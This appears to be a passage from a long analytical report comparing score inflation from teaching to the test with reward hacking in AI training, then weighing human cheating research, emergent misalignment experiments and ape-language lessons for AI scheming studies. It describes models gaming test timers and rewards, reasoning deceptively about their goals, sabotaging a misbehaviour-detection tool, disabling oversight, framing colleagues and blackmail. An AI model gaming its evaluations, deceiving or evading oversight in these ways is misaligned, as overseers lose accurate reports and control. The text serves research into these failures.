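The pupils' preparation seems to have worked for new questions in the style of Test B, but not for a different test of the same subject. If they had only memorised the official questions, they should have done worse on the parallel form, though practice on the official test a few weeks earlier may have helped them a little. The researchers also wrote their own test, which covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. They used pupils in other districts to correct for its difficulty, and the local pupils still scored 15 percentile points lower on it in mathematics and 7 lower in reading. The reading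 results were less consistent overall, and one comparison showed almost no gap.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay by a critic of this research, objects that Koretz and colleagues identified neither the district nor the tests. This anonymity makes the study hard to check, but districts would not take part without confidentiality, and one withdrew weeks before testing because of the political risk.

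A later study, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), compared the Texas state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an exam that has no consequences for individual schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, NAEP scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, substantially more than in the country as a whole. Pupils had clearly learned some mathematics, although the gains on the state test were even larger.

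*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is the most comprehensive recent comparison. It matches 628 two-year changes in state test scores with NAEP changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic. The average gain was 0.060 standard deviations on state tests and 0.014 on NAEP. The paper doesn't treat the whole difference as inflation, because a state test may cover material that the state's schools teach but NAEP leaves out.

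We know less about what teachers did to produce the gains. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. The review *Assessments in Education* (2022) describes a study by the economist Brian Jacob, who found improvements in mathematics and reading after Chicago introduced its accountability system. But Jacob also found that schools placed some pupils in special-needs programmes so that their results wouldn't count.

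### An agent with several tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an agent who has several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the employer pays for measured results, the agent moves effort towards the tasks that affect those results.

Suppose a teacher divides one unit of effort, spending x on tested topics and y on untested topics. More teaching helps pupils in both, but with diminishing returns. The test score is √x, and the true value of the teaching is √x + √y.

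| What the teacher maximises | x | y | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x + √y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| √x + ½√y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| √x | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A teacher who cares about all the topics splits effort evenly among them, while one who cares only about the score abandons the untested topics. The teacher in the middle row gives untested topics half their proper weight, which raises the score by 0.19 over an even split and lowers the true value by only 0.07. Abandoning those topics entirely, as in the bottom row, raises the score by just another 0.11 and lowers the true value by another 0.34. In this example, strong pressure does much more harm than mild pressure.

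The result assumes that total effort is fixed and that effort on tested topics does nothing for untested ones. If the reward made the teacher work twice as hard, spending both units of effort on tested topics would give a true value of √2, or 1.41, the same as the original even split. If total effort stayed fixed but half of the effort on tested topics also helped with untested ones, putting everything into the test would give a value of 1 + √0.5, or 1.71, and no other division would do better. This kind of overlap may help explain why training on automatic tests has made models better at programming.

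Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. The table gives their version of each variable beside its counterpart in a school.

| Variable | School | Model training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The education authority | The developer |
| Agent | The teacher | The model |
| Qualities, q₁ to q_N | What pupils could learn | Accuracy, clarity, security and so on |
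| Effort, eᵢ | Teaching time on each topic | Computation the model spends on each quality |
| Budget, B | The school year | The computation available |
| True weights, wᵢ | How much each topic matters to pupils | How much each quality matters to the developer |
| Measured qualities, K out of N | Tested topics | Qualities that affect the reward |
| Reward weights, rᵢ | How much each topic affects funding | How much each quality affects the reward |
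| Alignment gap, λ | How far funding drives the teacher | How far the evaluation signal drives the model |

Holmström and Milgrom's agent also dislikes effort and risk. Neither dislike has an obvious counterpart in training, and Wang and Huang leave both out. Their model behaves as if it weights a measured quality by λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an unmeasured one by (1 − λ)wᵢ. The middle row of the earlier table is the case where λ is ½ and all the true and reward weights are 1.

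### What follows from finite evaluation?

Wang and Huang start from five assumptions:

1. An output has at least two qualities that matter.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than the qualities do.
3. The model's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The model has limited resources to divide among the qualities.
5. Tools that a model can combine add further qualities, such as whether it used the output of one tool correctly in another.

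From the first four, together with the weights above, they prove that the model will put less than the ideal effort into unmeasured qualities, and that the result will be worth less than the best possible with the same resources. Training can still improve the model under this theorem. For example, if the best possible value is 1.41, a model that improves from 0.80 to 1.00 during training fits the theorem.

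Wang and Huang call the first five assumptions undeniable and conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but their proof also assumes that the reward gives some qualities no weight at all. Suppose instead that the developer in the example could reward √x + √y. That is a single number that depends on two qualities, so the second assumption still holds, but the model would split its effort evenly and there would be no distortion. Most real rewards probably do leave something out, but this doesn't follow from evaluation being finite.

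The fifth assumption leads to a second result, about models that use tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools give 10 + 45 = 55 qualities and a hundred give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with ten tools but only 10% with a hundred. As tools are added, coverage shrinks towards zero unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools. But this counts every quality equally, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter.

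Wang and Huang only conjecture what happens when a model can weaken the evaluation, for instance by producing work too complicated to check. They suggest that beyond some level of ability, a model would gain more from this than from improving its work, so a more capable model could be worth less to its developer. Their argument depends on evaluators catching less as models improve, and they have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation has the properties the argument requires.

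Wang and Huang call the two modes of gaming the "Goodhart regime" and the "Campbell regime". Evidence from schools offers some support for the distinction, but not for a threshold between the two regimes. *Assessments in Education* describes staff changing answers on completed exams, which corrupts the measure, but this happened in the same kinds of accountability systems as ordinary teaching to the test. Models have attacked evaluations more directly than Wang and Huang's conjecture requires. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites reports from the evaluation organisation METR that models manipulated a test's timer or used cached answers.

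### Rewards and results in training

Researchers can track both a reward and what it is meant to measure throughout training, which is much harder in a school. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning increased its reward from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 examples, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

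This failure is more severe than score inflation in schools. Pupils in Texas learned something, though less than their state scores suggested, while the legal model got much worse at its task.

The speed of the divergence depends on how the developer builds the reward. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a reward model to imitate an expert model's judgements. When the reward model learned only from the expert's scores, reinforcement learning over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round, even though the researchers updated it between rounds. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted over-optimisation significantly better.

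*EvalSafetyGap* reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases on a tool-use benchmark, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it fits the finding by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues that later models gamed their tasks more often.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect reward need not produce the curve often drawn for over-optimisation, in which true quality rises with the reward at first and then falls. A reward that is always exactly ten points too high is inaccurate but still ranks every output correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring output does no harm. Theoretical work that the paper reviews also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The result depends on whether the errors favour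 the outputs that training selects.

### Strong, weak and benign effects

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens for particular kinds of error. They write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ is the error. To represent optimisation, they consider only cases in which M is above some threshold m, and then raise m. They distinguish four outcomes:

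- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with the goal among the remaining cases, and the goal rises to its maximum.
- With a benign effect, the correlation disappears, but the goal still rises to its maximum.
- With a weak effect, the average value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- With a strong effect, the goal falls to its minimum.

If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, the effect is benign. For large m, the average value of the goal is roughly

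m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, this is 0.8m, so four-fifths of each extra point on the proxy is real. The correlation still falls towards zero, so a developer who saw only that might wrongly conclude that the reward had stopped working.

Majka and El-Mhamdi get a strong effect by using a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values are not very rare, and making large errors most likely when the goal is low. The highest proxy values then come almost entirely from error, and the average value of the goal falls to zero. Earlier work assumed that the error was independent of the goal. With a goal that rarely takes extreme values, it found a weak effect that got worse as the error's tail became heavier. In the new example, a lighter tail instead makes the goal fall faster. How the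 error depends on the goal can therefore matter as much as how large the error gets.

The legal model's collapse looks more like the strong effect than the benign one, but a single training run can't show what the tails are like. The theorem also describes picking the best cases from a fixed population, whereas drilling changes what pupils can do and training changes which outputs a model produces. Either may therefore create errors that were not in the original population.

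### Where the match breaks

The multitask model describes how effort ends up allocated, regardless of what causes that allocation. In a school, people choose where to put their effort, and a new teacher can read the rules and decide, before receiving any reward, whether to drop the topics that don't count.

Gradient descent strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not the result makes sense. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score responses containing apologies highly. Training made the language model exploit this so persistently that the optimisation collapsed. A person trying to please an examiner would be unlikely to keep apologising, so experience with teachers is a poor guide to which flaws a model will exploit.

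The two cases also differ in what limits the gaming. In the multitask model, λ is fixed while the agent chooses how to spend its effort. Funding may tempt a teacher without changing what the teacher cares about. But the updates that reinforce a hack change the same weights that hold whatever the model learned earlier about doing the job properly. Training may therefore raise λ, which would make the problem worse over time. The school comparison doesn't predict this.

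Language models have become more like teachers in one respect, because they can now reason about a test before answering it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that some models learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Such a model may work out a trick within a single attempt, but the training update still depends on whether the trick earned reward.

The two processes can also lead to the same loopholes. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a model to score highly in simulations of the original rules. They didn't ask it to look for loopholes, but its strategies matched 61% of the missing amendments. Without this training, the same number of sampled answers matched 54%, so the model already had most of this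 ability, and it may have read about some of the loopholes.

Reward hacking and teaching to the test are broadly alike in cause, because in both, rewarding part of a job draws effort away from the rest. The processes differ in detail because teachers can foresee what will be rewarded, while training has to come across a behavior before it can reinforce it.

### Do remedies from schools work?

An independent test can reveal an inflated score whatever caused the inflation, so Koretz and colleagues' method should work for models too. But the independent test must differ enough from the original. Their parallel form of the original test revealed almost no inflation, and a developer who tries a coding model on new problems with the same kind of automatic tests may also find nothing wrong.

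Developers can also audit during training. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), the researchers ran a stricter checker on a few problems at each step, choosing those with the fewest passing attempts. When they replaced the reward on those problems with the stricter checker's verdict, the rate of hacking late in training was 46%. When they penalised hacks on the same problems instead, the rate was 0.04%, and the model also gave more correct answers. Correcting the reward removes the gain only from hacks that are checked, while a penalty can also offset the gain from unchecked ones. But a larger penalty isn't always better. In another experiment, a heavy penalty cut hacking to 2%, but the rate later rose back to 45%.

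Using more measures helps in the multitask model. Suppose there are ten equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it. If a developer rewards K of them equally, an AI model with one unit of effort produces a total value of √K, which is 1.00 for one quality, 2.24 for five and 3.16 for all ten. The first few measures therefore help most.

Real measures are messier than this. Liu and colleagues added a rule whenever their model found a loophole, and the model then found subtler ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi think combining several proxies could make them more robust, but leave this to future work. Written comments worked well in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, which suggests that richer feedback may be more useful than another round of the same kind of score.

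Tolerating some gaming may sometimes be the best choice. *Assessments in Education* cites the economist Edward Lazear's argument that strong incentives can be the most efficient option when learning is very costly to monitor, even if they lead to teaching to the test. Automatic tests for code may be worth using for the same reason, particularly if passing them requires skills that are useful elsewhere.

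### The five questions

Research in education has established that scores on high-stakes tests tend to rise more than scores on other tests. The stronger claim that pupils learn nothing is false for mathematics in Texas and probably in many other places. Estimates of score inflation vary too much to apply a figure from schools to AI models.

Teachers' reports and poor results on unfamiliar tests both fit the multitask model's explanation of why teaching to the test happens. The same cause is present in AI training whenever a reward leaves out something that matters and improving what it rewards uses resources that the omitted quality needs. Developers can check the first condition by examining the reward. The second is less certain, because training can expand a model's abilities as well as redirect them.

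Whether the teacher's understanding undermines the analogy depends on the conclusion being drawn. It matters for predicting how soon gaming will start, which tricks will appear and whether the threat of punishment will deter it. It matters much less for the claim that a quality the reward doesn't measure is likely to suffer. The shared mathematics supports only this second kind of claim, and only where effort and reward have a clear meaning in both teaching and AI training.

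The parallel form helps with the last question, whether the analogy predicts something that a rival account denies. One rival explanation of a model's inflated scores is that it has memorised the answers to its training problems. If so, it should do badly on new problems even when the tests are of the same kind. The school findings suggest instead that it will do well on those problems and badly only when the style of testing changes. Researchers could train a coding model on one kind of automatic test and then give it new problems twice, once graded by tests of the same kind and once by experienced programmers who review the code thoroughly.

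## Do findings about human and animal psychology carry over to language models?

A common argument holds that people who cheat come to see themselves as cheats and behave worse in other parts of their lives, so a language model that learns to hack its rewards may also start to lie or sabotage its users' work. Experiments have found something like this in models, but the evidence about people is weaker. The comparison is also harder to interpret because language models learn from text that people wrote, much of it about people, so a model could resemble a person just by imitating descriptions of one.

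### Teaching a model to cheat

The best-known experiment is in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents, which were articles and blog posts written by another model. One trick ended the program before any test could run, while reporting success. Another replaced the equality check with one that always returns true. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks where such tricks earned reward.

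When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to behave badly on unrelated tests. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively about half the time. In one example reported by Mashable, the model reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers had it work on the code for their study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, for instance by deliberately writing a poor tool for detecting misbehaviour.

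This resembles a person cheating more closely than Betley and colleagues' experiments with insecure code did, because the model produced the cheating itself and received a reward for it. In the insecure code experiments, the model learned to copy bad examples that the researchers supplied.

Rewarding the model for good behaviour in ordinary chats improved its behaviour there, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks where it acted on its own. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a more encouraging result, that the misalignment was roughly half as large when the tricks worked only half the time.

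### Giving permission

MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented reward hacking from leading to other misalignment by changing a line of the training prompt to tell the model that hacking was acceptable. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder reports that misalignment was highest in the models given the strictest warnings against hacking and lowest in those encouraged to hack.

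Two groups had published this method, inoculation prompting, a month earlier. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code. The model still learned to write insecure code, but most of the emergent misalignment disappeared. A placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors didn't help. The effect therefore depends on what the prompt means, not just on the prompt being different in training and testing.

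Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct solutions and cheated less. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually limited it more afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

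Tan and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve self-image. Fine-tuning on an example raises the probability p that the model gives to the example's output, and the loss is −ln p. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01. The loss is 4.6, so training changes the weights a lot to make Spanish more likely. If the prompt already asks for Spanish and p is 0.9, the loss is only 0.1 and training changes the weights little. The model's behaviour without the prompt therefore changes much less.

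### Vaccines and villains

Despite its name, the method works differently from vaccination. A vaccine contains a weakened germ or a part of one, while an inoculated model trains on the bad examples at full strength. More importantly, a vaccinated body resists the germ when it meets it again, but Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts could still easily bring out the trait in an inoculated model. The training prompt is useful because it limits where the model learns to show the trait, but it doesn't make the model resistant.

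Anthropic itself compares the model to Edmund in Shakespeare's *King Lear*. As Mashable describes it, Edmund is an illegitimate son whom others label as bad, and he decides to be as evil as they think he is. But Edmund gets the label before he does anything wrong, while the model cheats first. A play also can't be evidence of how people react to labels, but it is the sort of text that language models learn from.

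Mowshowitz extends the claim to people, arguing that teaching any mind to do things it regards as bad in one place teaches it to do them everywhere, and that inoculation works on humans too. If so, the experiments on models are one case of something general about learning. Mowshowitz also quotes Oliver Habryka's objection that developers can't just permit reward hacking when the task is crucial. Permission may stop the cheating from spreading, but the model still cheats on the original task.

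### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly, because they have neither its training tasks nor Claude's weights. A team at the UK AI Security Institute built an open version, which Golechha, Black and Bloom describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to reward hack, but they showed misalignment in other settings much less consistently.

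Their results for Olmo-7B, a small model and one of the most misaligned, show why the average can mislead. In one test, the model runs a trading programme that will expand if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can frame someone. Olmo-7B did so 65% of the time but averaged only 2.4% on the other five tests, for an overall average of 12.8%. A person who had come to see themselves as wicked would presumably show it more evenly. The researchers also trained versions of their models on the same tasks with the tricks disabled, and Olmo-7B still drifted slightly towards misalignment, so cheating didn't cause all of the increase.

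In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) had more success with Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and inoculation prompting prevented the rise. They note that Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from the method. Both the spread of misalignment and the benefit of inoculation prompting therefore occur in some models, but neither occurs reliably across models and training methods.

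Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model adopted this view by every measure they used. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and judged its own hacks more favourably. Yet when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Part of the gap existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents alone raised misalignment on one test.

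If misalignment spread because the model disapproved of what it was doing, changing its opinion should have reduced the spread. But the documents may have changed only what the model says about hacking. Jose and Stastny favour a version of this explanation, but if it is right, a model's stated view of itself is poor evidence about what drives its behaviour.

### Misalignment that comes back

Inoculation prompting and other remedies can also look more successful than they are. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

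They found the same pattern after mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Further training on up to 10,000 good conversations didn't remove the problem either.

After inoculation prompting, the inoculation prompt itself could bring the misalignment back, as could harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Betley and colleagues had found no misalignment after training on insecure code that users requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 does become misaligned after this training,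 but only when a question contains cues from it, such as a mention of education.

People also behave differently in different settings, so these results don't rule out a human comparison. But they do count against the idea that the model has the same self-image in every setting. A person who decided they were a cheat would normally keep believing it whatever the topic, not only when someone mentioned fish.

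### Does cheating spread in people?

The argument from human cheating depends on three findings about people: that one dishonest act leads to other kinds of dishonest acts, that self-image is the reason, and that permission prevents this.

The evidence is mixed on whether one kind of wrongdoing leads people to commit others. In the 1920s the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were only a little more likely to be dishonest in a very different one. Later analyses of the data found a modest general tendency towards honesty, but that doesn't show that one dishonest act causes another. Neil Garrett and colleagues reported in 2016 that people's lies grew larger over repeated rounds of the same task, but this doesn't show that lying leads to other kinds of wrongdoing. Wrongdoing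 can also lead people to do good. Uri Gneezy and colleagues found in 2014 that people who had just behaved badly for money were more likely to give some to charity.

*The Counterfeit Self* (Gino, Norton and Ariely, 2010) reports the experiment closest to the claim about self-image. Participants who believed they were wearing counterfeit designer sunglasses cheated more on an unrelated task than those who believed theirs were genuine. Two of the three researchers also co-wrote a 2012 paper which reported that people are more honest on a form if they sign it at the top. That result failed to replicate in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. The sunglasses result may still be right, but it should carry little weight without independent replication.

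Another well-known 2008 study found that people stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, supposedly because the reminder made it harder to cheat and still feel honest. When 25 laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2018 report, the reminder made no difference.

According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people work out what they are like partly by observing what they do, so their behaviour could change their self-image. The classic evidence is a 1966 experiment in which homeowners who had agreed to display a small safe-driving sign were later much more willing to put up a large, ugly one. Later studies usually found a smaller effect, and some found none. In 2013 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that asking people not to "be a cheater" reduced cheating more than asking them not to "cheat". A similar finding about being "a voter" did not replicate in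 a larger field experiment in 2016, though the original researchers disputed whether the test was fair.

Evidence on official labels is somewhat better. A 2010 review of 29 randomised trials compared young offenders who went through the formal justice system with those the authorities released or sent to other services. Formal processing didn't reduce later offending and seemed to increase it slightly, but going to court changes much more than how people see themselves.

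The human counterpart of inoculation prompting would be an experiment on whether permission changes how people are affected by what they do. Psychologists have long believed that people who write an essay against their own opinion change their minds more if they chose to write it than if they were told to. If so, an instruction would protect people from drawing conclusions about themselves, much as the prompt seems to protect a model. In 2024, 39 laboratories tested this with nearly 5,000 people. Writing the essay shifted opinions, but having a choice made no significant difference. The study measured opinions, not honesty, but it doesn't support the claim that inoculation works on humans.

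The evidence that cheating spreads in people through self-image is therefore weaker than the argument assumes. Researchers now have better-controlled evidence that cheating can spread in some language models. The human studies can give researchers ideas for experiments, but they should change estimates of the probability that a given model will become misaligned very little.

### Playing a part

Even if better studies found the effect in people, a language model that behaved the same way might do so for a different reason. Novels, news reports and forum posts contain many characters who both cheat and lie, and few who write sabotaged code but are otherwise kind and honest. A model that learned to predict this text would link the traits, whether or not they go together in real people.

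Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, favours an explanation of this kind. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Evans says a chatbot plays the character of an assistant, and training on insecure code changes that character. Evans argues that a generally malicious assistant is more probable, given the text the model was trained on, than one that is malicious only when writing Python. Evans adds that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can also learn very narrow habits.

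Bayes' theorem can express the idea, though gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation and the numbers are invented. Suppose a model starts with the probabilities in the second column for each kind of character the assistant could be. A helpful assistant writes insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and each of the two malicious characters does so 50% of the time. The model then sees three examples of insecure code.

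| Character | At first | After three unrequested examples | After three requested examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98% | 0.04% | 98% |
| Malicious in general | 1.99% | 99.5% | 1.99% |
| Malicious only about code | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Both malicious characters are equally likely to write the insecure code, so the examples leave the ratio between them at its starting value of 199 to 1. The last column assumes that all three characters would be equally likely to write insecure code if the user asked for it. The examples would then be no evidence about the character, which would explain why permission works.

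Two experiments suggest that the character implied by the training data affects a model more than wrongdoing in the data does. Neither experiment trained a model on anything a person would feel guilty about. Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model then gave Hitler's name as its own and expressed his political views. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

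Descriptions alone can also change behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but showed no examples. Reward hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents.

Another possibility is that the model has learned to pursue reward itself. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents whatever is grading it and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Such a model might frame a colleague if this looked like success at the task, yet answer a casual question normally. Reward-seeking therefore fits Olmo-7B's uneven results better than an evil self-image does. It doesn't explain well why Anthropic's model played down the danger of drinking bleach, unless the model predicted that a grader would reward that answer.

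### Telling imitation from a shared process

A model that imitates a cheat may behave the same as one that has become a cheat, so more examples of human-like behaviour can't settle which is happening. It also isn't obvious what process models and people would share. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that comparisons between AI and human learning are more plausible when they concern what a learner does with feedback than when they concern the underlying mechanism. Networks need far more data than people do, and their learning algorithms have no known counterpart in the brain. For a comparison about feedback, the question is whether rewarding one kind of cheating changes other behaviour even in a learner that has never read that cheats are bad people.

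The most direct test would be to train a language model on text with no stories or discussion linking cheating to other wrongs, teach it to hack a reward and then run the usual misalignment evaluations. If misalignment still spread, imitation would be a much less likely explanation. The filtering would be difficult because a model can combine facts that look innocent separately, as the Hitler experiment showed. An agent that learns only from games avoids this problem, but it can do so few things that "behaving worse elsewhere" may have little meaning.

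Adding text to a model's training data is easier than removing it. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents they had written, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model didn't previously make. The model reasoned about morality in that way much more often after it had trained on these documents and then learned to hack, but not after either step alone. Descriptions of cheats can therefore determine what else a model picks up when it learns to cheat. This makes imitation a well-supported explanation for the spread of misalignment, though the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody has yet shown a process shared with humans or animals in a model that hadn't trained on the relevant text.

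Researchers could also look for cases where people's behaviour differs from what people write about it. The children Hartshorne and May studied were often dishonest in one setting and honest in another, while villains in stories tend to be bad in most respects. If a model trained to be dishonest in one setting became bad in most respects, it would be generalising as the stories do rather than as the children did.

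Sabotaging code is harmful even if the model is only imitating a saboteur, but the explanation affects which remedy to try. If the link comes from text, changing the text should eventually weaken it, although Jose and Stastny's failed attempt suggests that this may take far more than 56,000 documents.

### Lessons from ape-language research

People can also misread a model's behaviour because they expect it to be human-like. Summerfield and colleagues warn about this by comparing research on AI scheming with the attempts to teach apes sign language. Their comparison is between two groups of researchers, so it can be sound even if chimpanzees and language models have nothing in common.

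The ape language projects began with impressive reports. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, who ran the project with the chimpanzee Nim, was also hopeful at first, but he recorded the sessions, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Summerfield and colleagues also blame the field's mistakes on excitement about a remarkable idea, researchers' attachment to their animals and the lack of a clear theory of what counted as language.

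They see similar problems in studies of scheming. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and reported that it sometimes disabled oversight to do so. This may show that a model can scheme, but it is weaker evidence that a model tends to scheme without such encouragement. Other studies treat a model's written reasoning as a record of its thoughts, an assumption that is also disputed.

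The analogy does fairly well on the five questions this report has used for the other cases. Terrace's findings about Nim are well established, though the history is less one-sided than the warning suggests. In the early 1990s, the bonobo Kanzi responded correctly to about 70% of several hundred new spoken requests, in tests with precautions against cueing. The causes of the earlier mistakes are also present in AI research, where prompts can lead a model much as trainers led Nim, and where dramatic results attract attention.

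Defenders of the scheming research can point out that researchers can save every word a model produces and run the same scenario thousands of times with one sentence changed, which nobody could do with the chimpanzee Nim. This makes mistakes easier to find, but only if researchers look for them. Another difference is that a model's behavior can do harm even if the explanation for it is dull. If Nim was only signing for food, he didn't have language, but if a model blackmails someone because it is copying a plot from a novel, the victim still receives the threat. Summerfield and colleagues accept that the risk should be taken seriously, and say this is why they want better methods.

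If the analogy holds, some striking results should shrink under better controls. A study by Golechha and colleagues, from the same institute, partly supports this. They found that the original tests sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misaligned, and they corrected this before comparing their models with versions that had no opportunity to cheat. Most of the remaining effects were small, but the tendency to frame a colleague was not. OpenAI has since reported that several leading models, without special prompting, reason about what their graders want, so encouragement from researchers can't explain all of the worrying behaviour.

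A sceptic could object that Summerfield and colleagues drew their analogy from a field that failed. In the eighteenth century, many scholars dismissed anecdotal reports of stones falling from the sky that turned out to be true. The choice of analogy would matter a great deal if Summerfield and colleagues were arguing that models don't scheme. It matters less for their actual advice, because anyone can check whether a study has a control condition without knowing about ape research.

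## What does text similarity between two literatures measure?

Instead of relying on analogies that people choose, researchers can use a computer to compare the texts of research on teaching to the test and research on reward hacking. The result is a single number, called a literature similarity. Researchers have to make several choices before calculating it, and each choice can change the number a great deal.

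### From papers to vectors

A researcher first chooses which papers to include. Searching for a phrase such as "reward hacking" misses papers that use another name for the same thing. Selecting papers by a catalogue's subject labels can also fail, because the labels can be wrong. Treny Ortega (2026), in *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?*, analysed 500,000 papers from the catalogue OpenAlex and found a history book under Physics.

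An encoder then turns each paper into a vector, usually from its title and abstract alone. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each. A common way to get one vector for the paper is to average the token vectors. Many encoders ignore everything beyond a fixed number of tokens. In Treny Ortega's study, one popular encoder cut text from half the papers this way, and another cut text from a fifth. The choice of text matters about as much as the choice of encoder. Leaving out the abstracts replaced, on average, 71% of the 25 papers closest to a given paper, while switching to another encoder replaced 69%.

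Papers also discuss ideas that their authors don't hold. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (Albayrakoglu and Aydin, 2026) used eight encoders to compare encyclopedia entries on three theories of ethics. Removing the passages about rival theories, along with names, headings and some other material, lowered similarity in 23 of 24 comparisons. An abstract on reward hacking that mentions schools as an illustration could likewise look closer to education research than its findings are.

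To compare two papers, researchers usually calculate the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

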